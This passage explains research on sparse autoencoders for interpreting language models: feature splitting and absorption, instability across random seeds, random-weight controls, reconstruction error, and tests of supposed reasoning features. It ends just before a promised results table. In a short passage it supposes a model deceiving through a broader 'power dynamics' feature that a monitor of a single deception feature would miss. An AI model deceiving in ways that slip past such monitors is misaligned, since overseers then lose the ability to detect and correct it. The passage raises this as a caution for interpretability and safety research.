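Leask and colleagues trained eight autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, an early language model, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features. If a larger dictionary only describes the same things in finer detail, its features should add nothing new to a smaller one. They tested this by moving features from the larger dictionary into the smaller one, a method called stitching, and measuring the reconstruction error.

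Suppose an activation is (3, 4, 2) and the small dictionary rebuilds it as (3, 4, 0), with a squared error of 4. Adding a feature that contributes (0, 0, 2) removes the error, so it supplies something the small dictionary missed. Adding a feature that contributes (3, 0, 0) instead gives (6, 4, 0) and raises the error to 13. The small dictionary already covered that part, so this feature can only replace its counterpart there.

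Testing every combination would take too long, so Leask and colleagues sorted features by cosine similarity. In GPT-2, a feature tended to reduce the error if its direction had a similarity below 0.7 to every direction in the smaller dictionary. By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary were new compared with the smallest. One of them responded to "make sure", and its nearest counterparts had similarities of about 0.3. The smallest dictionary's error was 0.59 higher on text where this feature was active than on other text, compared with 0.29 higher for the larger dictionary.

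The smallest dictionary is therefore incomplete, and new features kept appearing each time the dictionary size doubled, up to 12,288. A researcher with a single dictionary has little idea how much is missing from it. These results don't prove that every dictionary is incomplete, and Leask and colleagues did not test the very large ones that AI companies have trained.

### Features that split and features that combine

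Many of the remaining features in a larger dictionary come from feature splitting, in which one broad feature becomes several narrower ones. Bricken and colleagues found an example in base64, an encoding that turns data into strings of letters and digits. In a dictionary of 512 features, one feature responded to base64 text in general. A dictionary of 4,096 had three base64 features, which responded to letters, digits, and strings that encode ordinary text. A dictionary of 16,384 had many more.

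The tokenizer merges neighbouring digits into one token, so a token made of digits is rarely followed by another. Accordingly, the narrower feature for digits gave much less support to digits as the next token than the one for letters did. The split matches a difference in the model's predictions, which is some evidence that the model itself distinguishes the two cases. Some researchers look for units in the weights instead, partly because they expect this to avoid splitting.

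Leask and colleagues also found features in larger dictionaries that each resembled several features from a smaller one, so larger dictionaries don't only split features into more detailed ones. They illustrate this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, and use two of them for a blue square. A larger dictionary can have nine features, one for each combination, and use only one for a blue square.

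The standard training loss favours the nine combinations. Suppose "blue" and "square" have directions at right angles and are both present with strength 1. The loss penalises the sum of feature strengths, which is 2 when both features are used. A single "blue square" feature rebuilds the same activation with a strength of √2, about 1.41. Training will therefore favour combined features even if the network processes colour and shape separately. In this case, enlarging the dictionary moves it further from the network's own units.

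### Decomposing the features themselves

Leask and colleagues tested whether real features are combinations of this kind by training a meta-autoencoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on the feature directions of another autoencoder. It rebuilt 49,152 directions from a dictionary of 2,304 meta-features, using about four per direction.

A feature for Albert Einstein, for example, decomposed into meta-features for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A feature for the Android operating system decomposed into meta-features for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. In a test of 1,000 features, a language model read descriptions of a feature's meta-features and had to pick the matching feature out of five. It was right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

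The decompositions into meta-features accounted for only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions. A comparison with ordinary autoencoders provides stronger support. The meta-features resembled the features of a small autoencoder trained directly on activations, and replacing them with their closest counterparts from such an autoencoder made the reconstructions only slightly worse. Features in the large dictionary are therefore, to a considerable extent, mixtures of features that a small dictionary also finds.

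The Einstein feature could be a functional unit even though its direction is a sum. Most of the information a model stores about Einstein doesn't follow from "famous German scientist". The feature has cohesion if later layers respond to the whole direction in a way that they don't respond to its parts. If they only use the parts separately, the autoencoder learned the feature because it shortened the description of the activations.

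Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size is right for every purpose and recommend trying several for each task. If so, the measured size of a unit depends partly on how it is measured, as it did when chess players picked up pieces by hand.

### Features with holes in them

Splitting is fairly harmless if each piece has a clear meaning. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a more troublesome pattern while studying how the language model Gemma-2-2B identifies a word's first letter. One feature seemed to detect words starting with S, but it was inactive on "short". The model could spell the word, and a probe could read its first letter from the activation. The information was in another feature, which responded to variants of "short".

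This second feature's direction had a similarity of 0.12 to the probe's direction for S, about a fifth of the first feature's. But the second feature was about five times as active as the first, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S" to the activation. Ablating it had by far the largest effect on the model's answer for "short". When Chanin and colleagues removed the S component from its direction and repeated the ablation, the effect disappeared.

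Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption. It has the same cause as the blue square example. Every occurrence of "short" starts with S, so one merged feature can represent both. They reproduced absorption with four invented features whose directions were at right angles to one another. When the features occurred independently, an autoencoder recovered all four. When the second occurred only alongside the first, the autoencoder learned one feature that fired when the first occurred without the second, and another whose direction was the sum of both. The loss was lower for these learned features than for the invented ones, which were the correct units. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, and more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries.

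Absorption can mislead researchers who use ablation. Setting the S feature to zero on "short" changes nothing, because the feature is already zero there, so a researcher might conclude that the model ignores the first letter of that word.

Outside spelling tasks, features also fail to respond to some texts that should activate them. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, took texts that activated a feature, had a language model write similar ones, and checked whether the feature responded to them. Of 1,347 features that had scored well on interpretability, 82 responded to at most half of the new texts and 23 to at most a fifth. Flaws in the new texts do not obviously explain these failures, since human judges rated 79 per cent of those that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its usual examples, compared with 83 per cent of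 texts that had activated it. Features from larger dictionaries again responded to fewer of the new texts on average.

### Changing only the random seed

Researchers choose an autoencoder's dictionary size and sparsity penalty deliberately, but the random seed, which sets its starting weights, is not supposed to matter. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model, using the same data in the same order and changing only the seed.

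They paired the features of the two dictionaries one to one to maximize their average similarity, once using the directions that the encoder reads and once using those that the decoder writes. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42 per cent of the roughly 32,000 features met this standard, as did 30 per cent in a dictionary of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B.

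Training more autoencoders reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine autoencoders, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical dictionary still appeared in none of the other eight. A sizeable share of these had accurate descriptions. Some features with no match between the first two runs also made sense. For example, one run had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the other had no close counterpart. Features found in many runs were easier to interpret on average, but a feature can have a sensible description without appearing in another run.

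The amount of agreement depends on the method. Paulo and Belrose mostly used TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features instead of penalising feature strengths. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues ran a larger experiment in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), training 96 TopK autoencoders with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs. This is more agreement than Paulo and Belrose found, but the dictionaries were smaller, the model was different, and only the decoder directions had to match.

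Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95 per cent of runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5 per cent. The table shows how the shares of stable and unstable features varied with the type of autoencoder and the number of features active at once.

| Type | Active features | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on strengths | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
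| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |

The older penalty gives much more stable features but reconstructs the activations less well. Stability therefore depends partly on the method, and a very stable method can still be wrong. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in autoencoders with this penalty too, so a feature could fail to activate on the same relevant inputs in every run. Recurrence is still some evidence about the network. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable features disappeared.

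Even two autoencoders with identical dictionaries can represent the same activation with different features. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that, for some dictionaries, encoders that activate different features can be equally accurate. For example, take three features with directions A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). The activation (6, 4) equals 6A + 4B and also 3A + 5C. Both answers are equally accurate for an autoencoder that keeps two features, so whether B is "active" depends on the encoder. Nelson and colleagues reduced the problem by changing the architecture and training. They treat agreement between runs as a precondition for finding the network's true features, since runs that disagree can't all be right.

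### Subspaces that recur

When a feature does not reappear, the second autoencoder may have missed that part of the activations, or it may have divided the same part differently. Suppose one run learns the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another learns (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. The highest similarity between directions across the two runs is 0.67, so no feature counts as reappearing at a threshold of 0.7. Yet both sets span the same three-dimensional subspace, so each direction in one set is a mixture of the directions in the other.

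Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. They computed the main dimensions spanned by the unstable features from one run and used them to approximate the unstable features from other runs. This worked almost as well as using dimensions computed from those other runs themselves. The subspace that unstable features occupy therefore recurs across runs, even though the individual features don't.

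Leask and colleagues cite work in which the reconstructed activations for the names of weekdays form a circle. This finding suggests that some units span more than one direction. A circle needs two dimensions, and no pair of axes is more correct than any other, so an autoencoder might learn different axes on each training run.

But the recurring subspace in GPT-2 is too big to be a unit of that kind. The unstable features span about 60 per cent of the layer's dimensions, measured by effective rank, and even two random subspaces of that size would overlap considerably. This result is a reason to look for small groups of directions that recur together, but it does not identify them. Barez and colleagues similarly note that broad clusters of meaning may be more consistent across seeds than single features, and they recommend reporting stability alongside reconstruction error.

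Gerasimov and colleagues also tested how much the unstable features matter by feeding GPT-2 reconstructed activations with some features removed. They removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones because unstable features are active less often. Removing the unstable features still had a much smaller effect on the model's next-token predictions. The choice of random seed therefore mainly affects the features that matter less for prediction.

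### Asking what the whole set should look like

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* takes a different approach, starting from what people need an explanation to do. In this paper, Zhang and Wang (2026) argue that a dictionary should supply atomic interpretable units, the basic items in terms of which a researcher explains an output. They derive five criteria from this goal:

- **Non-redundancy:** no two features represent the same concept.
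- **Completeness:** every relevant concept has a feature.
- **Monosemanticity:** each feature represents only one concept.
- **No dead units:** every feature is active on some inputs.
- **Sparsity:** only a few features are active on any one input.

The first four criteria amount to a one-to-one match between features and concepts, which depends on having the right number of features. If there are too few, some concepts lack a feature or share one, and if there are too many, some features are dead or duplicate others. The right number depends on how finely one divides the concepts. "Mathematics" may be one concept or a hundred, and the five criteria don't determine which.

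The framework's most useful practical contribution is to weight features by how much they are used. Zhang and Wang define a feature's dominance on an input as its share of the total strength:

dominance of feature i = fᵢ / (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

A feature's dominance is its share of the total activation strength, so if three features are active with strengths 6, 3 and 1, their dominances are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Across hundreds of autoencoders, the ten most frequently active features had a median combined dominance of 7.8 per cent, and over 30 per cent in some autoencoders. The dominant features were also less interpretable and more redundant than the rest. An average over all features can therefore overstate how well a dictionary explains a typical activation.

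Zhang and Wang say that the criteria are necessary but not sufficient for causal use, because causal use also depends on what later layers do with a feature. A dictionary could match human concepts perfectly while the network computes with something else.

### The neurons as a rival set

The network's own neurons are an obvious alternative, since no extraction method constructs them and they leave no reconstruction error. Researchers had mostly given up on them because of polysemanticity. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons measured neurons in the wrong place. They used the values just after the MLP's nonlinear function, which acts on each value separately, instead of the MLP's final outputs used in earlier work.

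They looked for circuits, small sets of units that are enough to produce a behaviour, in Llama 3.1 8B. The task was to choose the right verb form, such as "are" after "The parents". To test a circuit, they replaced every unit outside it with its average and computed

faithfulness = (circuit score − baseline) / (full model score − baseline)

The score is the model's preference for the correct verb form over the wrong one, and the baseline is the score with every unit ablated. If the full model scores 4, the circuit alone 3.8, and the baseline 0, then the faithfulness is 0.95. The researchers also ablated the circuit and left everything else intact, which should make the preference vanish.

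A circuit of about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both tests, comparable to circuits built from autoencoder features. Circuits made from the MLP's final outputs had to be about 100 times larger. Part of the improvement came from a better method for estimating which units matter. With the older method, neurons needed somewhat larger circuits than features did. So the search method, as well as the units, affects how sparse the units appear.

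In a second experiment, the model had to name the capital of the state containing a given city. For the question about Dallas, Arora and colleagues picked 23 neurons and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Amplifying or suppressing a group changed the model's top answer for five of the six. Scaling a single neuron switched the answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions.

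On verb agreement, circuits described in autoencoder features are not much smaller than circuits described in neurons. They should be if features were the network's real units and neurons were arbitrary mixtures of them, so this result removes one argument for preferring features. It doesn't establish that each neuron is a functional unit, because 200 neurons might form a handful of groups that work together. Arora and colleagues say researchers need principled ways to cluster the neurons in a circuit. A neuron with a clear role in one task may also do unrelated things in other text.

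### Useful without being unique

Paulo and Belrose suggest treating a dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activations. Different dictionaries can then divide the same activations differently and each be useful for its purpose. Someone who wants to detect harmful requests needs a feature that detects them reliably, whether or not another seed would have produced the same one. This is a good defence of sparse autoencoders as tools, but accepting it means giving up the claim that a feature is a unit of the network merely because an autoencoder returned it.

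It also means no longer treating one dictionary as a complete list of a model's features. Some researchers hoped to use such a list to check, for example, that a model will never lie. If a third of the features in a dictionary appear in none of eight others, the absence of a feature for lying is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent lying.

A network could have definite units even if sparse autoencoders do not find a unique set. In Chanin and colleagues' invented example, the correct features existed, but the autoencoder learned different ones. Gerasimov and colleagues built a similar case, with 80 features in general positions and 20 in a shared plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly on every run, but the other 20, which were just as real, reappeared only about a quarter of the time. A feature that appears in only one run might likewise be a functional unit that the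 other runs missed.

Different dictionaries can also be correct at different scales, as chess players could divide one position into larger or smaller groups of pieces. Hu and colleagues recommend looking for what stays the same across runs and revising the proposed unit to match it. That could mean replacing a single feature with a group of directions. Researchers would then have to test the group by intervening on all of it and on its parts.

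## Reconstruction error and random controls for sparse autoencoders

Even if a dictionary is only one of many useful descriptions, it should describe the activations well. Researchers usually check this with explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstructions capture:

explained variance = 1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the activations)

Very different dictionaries can achieve a perfect score of 1. A proof in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses activations that all lie along one line. Suppose one of them is (6, 0, 0). One dictionary can rebuild it from the directions (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 0), each with strength 5. Another can use (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8) at the same strength. Neither makes any error, although one feature would have been enough and each direction in one dictionary has a cosine similarity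 of only 0.36 with each direction in the other. Ablating the first feature of the first dictionary leaves (3, −4, 0), whose second entry is a value the network never produces. Real activations vary in many more ways and so constrain the dictionary more, but low error alone can't show that it found the right directions.

Reconstruction can also stop improving long before the features settle. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* followed autoencoders trained on a small network that does arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction error levelled off by the 20th pass through the data. At that point, dictionaries trained from different random seeds agreed no more than random dictionaries would, but their agreement kept rising for over 1,000 passes.

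### Known features in artificial data

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether autoencoders could recover known features from artificial activations. They built the 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 features that occurred with realistically varied frequencies. The autoencoders explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but three of the four designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent.

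The features in this test occurred independently of one another, and Korznikov and colleagues argue that realistic correlations would only make the task harder. But the test was also harder than a real task in one way, because random directions overlap much more in a small space. Two random directions have a typical similarity of about 0.1 in the test's 100 dimensions, compared with about 0.02 in the 2,304 dimensions of the language model Gemma-2-2B. The test had 32 features per dimension, the same ratio as in the dictionaries they trained on Gemma, but this does not remove the difference in overlap. The recovery rate of 7 to 9 per cent is therefore not an estimate for language models.

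Other artificial tests have given much better results. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, planted 512 features in 256 dimensions, and their autoencoders recovered them almost perfectly with a suitable sparsity penalty. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, describe an experiment with 128 planted features. TopK recovered 98.4 per cent of them when it kept 20 features active, but only 23.4 per cent when it kept 50. Autoencoders can therefore find the right features under some conditions, but a researcher studying a real model doesn't know whether those conditions hold, and a good reconstruction score doesn't show that they do.

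### Autoencoders with random parts

Since real models come without a list of correct features, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with three restricted kinds:

- **Frozen decoder:** the feature directions stay at random values, and training adjusts only when and how strongly each feature is active.
- **Frozen encoder:** a fixed random projection determines when each feature is active, and training adjusts only the directions.
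- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

The researchers used three tests besides reconstruction. For interpretability, a language model described a feature from its strongest examples, then used the description to judge which of 100 passages activated it. For probing, a classifier had to predict a property such as sentiment from the single most relevant feature. Guessing scores 0.5 on both of these tests. For editing, the researchers replaced some feature strengths for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" to change which country the model places Paris in, but not which language it says is spoken there. The editing score averages success at changing the target fact and at leaving other facts alone.

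In the headline comparisons, the controls scored 0.87 on interpretability against 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. These figures come from different controls. The table shows results for each control separately, for one design at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three seeds.

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
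|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |

No single control matches the trained autoencoder on every measure. The headline probing score comes from the frozen decoder, which does much worse at editing. The editing and interpretability scores come from the soft-frozen decoder, which does worse at probing. With the frozen encoder, only about 30 per cent of features scored above 0.7 on interpretability.

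The editing scores are also further apart than they look, because an edit that changes nothing should score about 0.5. It fails on the target but leaves every other fact alone. One control on Llama-3-8B explained none of the variance and still scored 0.485. The frozen decoder's 0.554 is therefore closer to the score of an edit that changes nothing than to the trained autoencoder's 0.720. In the Llama layer, even the fully trained autoencoders scored only about 0.53, so a control can come close to them there without editing well.

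Across all layers and models, the trained autoencoders did significantly better than the random controls in 41 of 60 comparisons on probing and editing. Each comparison used three seeds, so the other 19 are weak evidence that the controls are equally good.

Interpretability and probing depend on when a feature is active, which a model with a frozen decoder can still learn, so its good probing score is not very surprising. The frozen encoder is the stricter control for both tests. It did worst at probing, but its score of 0.638 is still well above guessing. Korznikov and colleagues explain that among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance. This is a good reason not to treat one successful feature as evidence that the whole dictionary is right.

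### How random a soft-frozen direction is

The soft-frozen decoder gave the most striking results, but its directions are only partly random. Let r be a feature's random starting direction. At a similarity of exactly 0.8, the feature's final direction is

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

Here u can be any direction at right angles to r, and all three directions have length 1. Since 0.6 squared is 0.36, training can set 36 per cent of the feature direction's squared length. If u is a concept's direction, the feature has a cosine similarity of 0.6 to that concept, about 30 times what is typical for a random direction in Gemma.

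Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of an arbitrary concept's direction falling within the permitted range of any of the 73,728 features is below 10⁻³¹⁵. An exact match is therefore practically impossible, but a feature can carry a lot of information about a concept without one. Several features can also represent a concept together. If four features each have a component of 0.6 along the concept's direction and are active with strength 1, those components add up to 2.4, while the random parts partly cancel and add up to about 1.6.

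Korznikov and colleagues also tried stricter limits. With a minimum similarity of 0.95, training can determine at most slightly less than 10 per cent of each direction's squared length. Explained variance fell to 0.691, but the editing score was still 0.681. They conclude that the editing test does not detect whether an autoencoder has learned meaningful directions.

The soft-frozen result doesn't show that random directions work as well as learned ones, because the small learned part seems to matter a great deal. The soft-frozen decoder started from directions drawn uniformly at random, whereas the frozen decoder in the table used random directions matched to the statistics of real activations. When Korznikov and colleagues completely froze uniformly drawn directions, the editing score was 0.562. Letting training choose a tenth of the squared length therefore closed about three quarters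 of the gap to the fully trained autoencoder.

The controls still show that an autoencoder can score well on standard tests without being free to learn the right directions. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not rejecting the method. They recommend that anyone proposing a new design train the three controls alongside it and report the difference in scores on each test.

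### Autoencoders trained on random networks

Heap and colleagues randomised the language model instead of the autoencoder. They replaced the weights of Pythia models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) with random numbers and trained autoencoders on the resulting activations. A random network has learned nothing, so features found in it can't be units of a learned computation. For comparison, they gave a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token, so the same word produced a different input each time it appeared.

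Each feature's score measured how accurately a language model, given a description of the feature, predicted whether the highlighted tokens in a passage activated it. In the largest Pythia model, features from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained one, while the noise control scored close to chance. The trained network had a clearer advantage in the smallest models.

Features from the random networks help explain their high scores. One feature's strongest activations were all on the word "small", and its description mentioned adjectives of size. Another responded to the word "tasks". A random network still turns each word into a consistent pattern, so an autoencoder can find a feature for the word and a language model can describe it.

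Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of trained models, while features in random models stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Only the trained models had features that responded to many different tokens and still matched their descriptions, a difference that the average interpretability score does not show.

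A simple calculation shows how sparse structure can survive random weights. Suppose an activation is the sum of two concepts with strengths z₁ and z₂:

x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂

Multiplying by any matrix W gives

Wx = z₁(Wd₁) + z₂(Wd₂)

The concepts point in new directions, but their strengths are the same and just as few are active. Experiments with toy networks suggested that random networks with a nonlinear step can also make their inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open which explanation matters more. They also point out that an autoencoder may be describing a random network correctly, since passing along the input's structure is a simple form of computation.

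Other tests, such as Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison across seeds for GPT-2, separate trained from random networks more clearly. Heap and colleagues also cite work on chess-playing models, where autoencoders extracted far more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They suggest that useful chess concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, may not be rare in the way that many words are. If so, the input has less sparsity for a random network to preserve.

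### Features of the data and features of the model

A feature extracted from a trained network might also reflect the text used to extract it more than the network's computation. The essay *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features …?* gives the hypothetical example of a language model trained on text that excludes Wikipedia. If an autoencoder is then trained on the model's activations for text that includes Wikipedia, it may learn a feature for Wikipedia's citation style because this makes the activations easier to compress, even though the model's training provided no incentive to dedicate a direction to that style.

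The second example has more serious consequences. An autoencoder trained on a model playing strategy games might find a feature for strategic deception. The model might actually use a broader "power dynamics" feature, and the deceptive moves in those games might happen to cluster in one direction. Someone monitoring that direction would then miss deception that the broader feature produced in other situations.

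Training the autoencoder on the model's own training data would not necessarily help, because a concept can be common in the data without the model using it. The essay proposes a test in which someone receives five real features and five made-up ones with similar properties, and must identify the real ones without access to the dataset. If the model computes with the real features, its weights should process them differently from the made-up ones. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim looked for such a difference, but they took their directions from matched prompts instead of an autoencoder.

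The choice of training text affects how well a dictionary fits. In *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), autoencoders trained on clinical text explained more of Gemma-2-9B's activity in that domain than general-purpose ones did. The clinical features could still be real, since a general dictionary may lack room for specialised features. But two dictionaries for the same network can differ just because researchers chose different text.

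### What the reconstruction leaves out

Researchers sometimes call the part of an activation that an autoencoder fails to reconstruct "dark matter". Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that linear formulas can predict much of this error from the original activation, so it is not all random noise that researchers could safely ignore. They used published autoencoders for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B.

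The formulas usually accounted for 70 to 95 per cent of the variation in the size of the error. They accounted for 15 to 72 per cent of the variation in the error itself, including its direction. Larger and smaller autoencoders also reconstructed mostly the same tokens poorly. The errors are therefore systematic, and some parts of the activations seem consistently hard to capture.

Engels and colleagues divided the error into a part that a linear formula can predict and a remainder. The predictable part shrank as dictionaries grew, which suggests that it contains features the smaller dictionaries had not learned. In the middle layers, the remainder stayed about the same size as long as the number of active features stayed the same. A new autoencoder trained on the remainder had a higher error than one trained on the predictable part, and its features were about five percentage points less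 interpretable. In the clinical autoencoders, too, the error was smaller but less of it was linearly predictable.

A larger dictionary may therefore never remove all of the error. Some of the network's activity may be dense, with many things present at once, and so poorly suited to a method that allows only a few active features. Shi and colleagues caution that this is a proposed explanation, not an identified set of features. They add that approximating activations on a curved surface more finely takes more features, but this alone doesn't imply a permanent error.

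### Whether the error is worse than noise

In early 2024, Wes Gurnee reported that autoencoder errors in GPT-2 were "pathological". Replacing an activation with its reconstruction changed the model's predictions much more than moving it the same distance in a random direction. This suggested that the autoencoders were losing information that was especially important for the model's predictions.

The comparison depends on how the random direction is chosen. Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, and a direction chosen uniformly at random mostly misses the ones that affect later layers. For example, if 90 of an activation's 100 dimensions had no effect on later layers, about 90 per cent of the squared length of such noise would have no effect either. An autoencoder's error is more likely to lie in directions the network uses.

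Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the test with a fairer comparison. They took the difference between two other activations, either real or randomly generated with matching statistics, and moved the original activation in that direction by the same distance as the reconstruction had moved it. Reconstructions still did far more damage than noise equally likely to point in any direction. But in layer 6, which Lee and Heimersheim studied most closely, reconstructions did about as much damage as the new kind of noise, and the two were generally close in other layers. Engels and colleagues say Gurnee's effect disappeared with the better baseline. Lee and Heimersheim are more cautious, because the comparison varied considerably between layers.

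Another experiment suggests that reconstructions are fairly normal inputs to GPT-2. Giglemiani and colleagues moved activations step by step towards various targets and recorded when the output changed fastest. On average, this happened at step 41.1 for real activations, 41.5 for their reconstructions and 52.5 for random points. The small delay for reconstructions suggests some loss of information, but they behaved much more like real activations than like random points.

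The early evidence that autoencoder errors are unusually harmful has mostly not held up. The errors still matter, because noise that resembles real activations also disrupts a model. Engels and colleagues found that both parts of the error, including the part that larger dictionaries fail to remove, harmed Gemma's predictions roughly in proportion to their size.

The errors can also carry information that a particular task needs. *What is the functional role of SAE errors?* reports preliminary results on how Gemma-2-2B chooses a verb after phrases such as "The girls that the assistants hate". It describes the computation as a circuit of autoencoder features and errors. Removing the errors from the activations that pass between layers damaged performance much more than removing them from the MLP and attention outputs. An explanation that listed only the features would omit part of what the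 model used.

These errors complicate ablation as well. If researchers replace an activation with an edited reconstruction, they remove the error along with the feature. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend an edit that keeps the error:

new activation = original activation + (edited reconstruction − original reconstruction)

Suppose an autoencoder reconstructs the activation (3, 10, 9) as (3, 10, 8), and one feature contributes (3, 4, 0) to that reconstruction. Removing the feature from the reconstruction gives (0, 6, 8), which also lowers the last entry by 1 because of the reconstruction error. The recommended edit subtracts the feature's contribution from the original activation instead. This gives (0, 6, 9), so any change in the output comes from removing the feature. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that the network may never produce this edited activation by itself.

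## Interventions on features that seem to stand for a concept

An edit that keeps the reconstruction error isolates the effect of one feature, but a researcher still has to decide which of thousands of features to edit. Researchers usually look for features that are more active on text involving a concept than on other text, then steer or ablate the best candidates. Checking that choice is fairly easy for a concept like cheese but much harder for reasoning, because reasoning text also has its own vocabulary, and a feature may be responding to those words instead.

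### How researchers select "reasoning features"

Several groups have reported features for reasoning in language models. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, selected features in the same way and then tried to prove the label wrong. They presented the study at ICML, a machine-learning conference, as *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*

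They ran several Gemma and Llama models on short passages of 64 tokens. The reasoning passages came from step-by-step solutions to hard maths problems and from reasoned answers to general questions, and the ordinary passages came from web text. They recorded each feature's highest activation in each passage and computed a standard measure of difference, Cohen's d:

d = (average on reasoning text − average on ordinary text) / pooled standard deviation

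A feature that averages 6 on reasoning text and 2 on ordinary text, with a standard deviation of 4, has a d of 1. For each combination of model, layer and reasoning dataset, Ma and colleagues kept the 100 features with the highest d. The average d of these groups ranged from 0.68 to 1.04, so the features distinguished the two kinds of text fairly well, though a count of the word "therefore" might also distinguish them.

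Autoencoders may be especially prone to finding such words. Suppose that activations on reasoning text always contain a cue for "wait" with strength 3, along with a pattern of the same total length that varies from passage to passage and spreads evenly over 100 directions, with 0.3 in each. A sparsity penalty of λ = 1 lowers each strength by 0.5 and sets any below 0.5 to zero. The cue keeps a strength of 2.5, but the pattern disappears, even if the dictionary has a feature for every direction. Ma and colleagues prove a general version of this, but they offer it as motivation for their tests and not as a full account of how autoencoders train.

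### Trigger words and counterexamples

Ma and colleagues first tested whether trigger words alone could activate each feature. They found the tokens and short phrases that activated the feature most strongly in the reasoning passages, then inserted a few into ordinary passages, for example by adding three tokens at the start or replacing random words. A feature that represents reasoning should not activate just because the word "wait" appears in a news report.

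Depending on the configuration, between 45 and 90 per cent of features became significantly more active, counting effects as small as d = 0.2. Across the 14 main configurations, 44 per cent of features showed a large increase (d of at least 0.8), 12 per cent a medium one, 18 per cent a small one and 26 per cent a negligible one. The method is biased towards counting features as word detectors, because it classifies each feature by its strongest result from several ways of inserting words. This bias could explain some of the small effects, but hardly the large ones.

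A feature that responds to "wait" might still matter for reasoning, since a model that has just written "wait" may be about to check its work. The test shows that the feature can be active when the text contains no reasoning, but not what later layers do with the feature.

Ma and colleagues then took 248 of the features that had responded little to inserted words and used another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to look for counterexamples. Gemini was given the passages and tokens that activated a feature most, and it produced a hypothesis about the pattern the feature detects. It then wrote ordinary text that fits the pattern, and reworded reasoning passages without changing the argument. Ordinary text counted as a counterexample if it activated the feature more than half as strongly as the feature's maximum on reasoning passages, and a reworded passage counted if activation fell below 5 per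 cent of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three of each.

None of the 248 features was judged to be a genuine reasoning feature, and Gemini rejected 236 of them with high confidence. Many activated on openers such as "Let's break down" or textbook phrases such as "We are given".

This is strong evidence against the label for these features, but the score of zero partly reflects how hard the test is. Tian and colleagues had already found that some features with good descriptions fail to respond to many new texts of the right kind, so an ordinary feature might also fail after ten rounds of searching for counterexamples. Running the same search on features for a simpler concept, such as French text, would show how much of the failure is specific to reasoning. Ma and colleagues also note that reasoning could be spread over many features, which a test of single features would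 miss.

### Steering and benchmark scores

In a small steering experiment, Ma and colleagues took the top three features from one layer of Gemma-3-12B and added each feature's direction to the activations at twice the feature's maximum strength on reasoning text. The table gives the share of correct answers on AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

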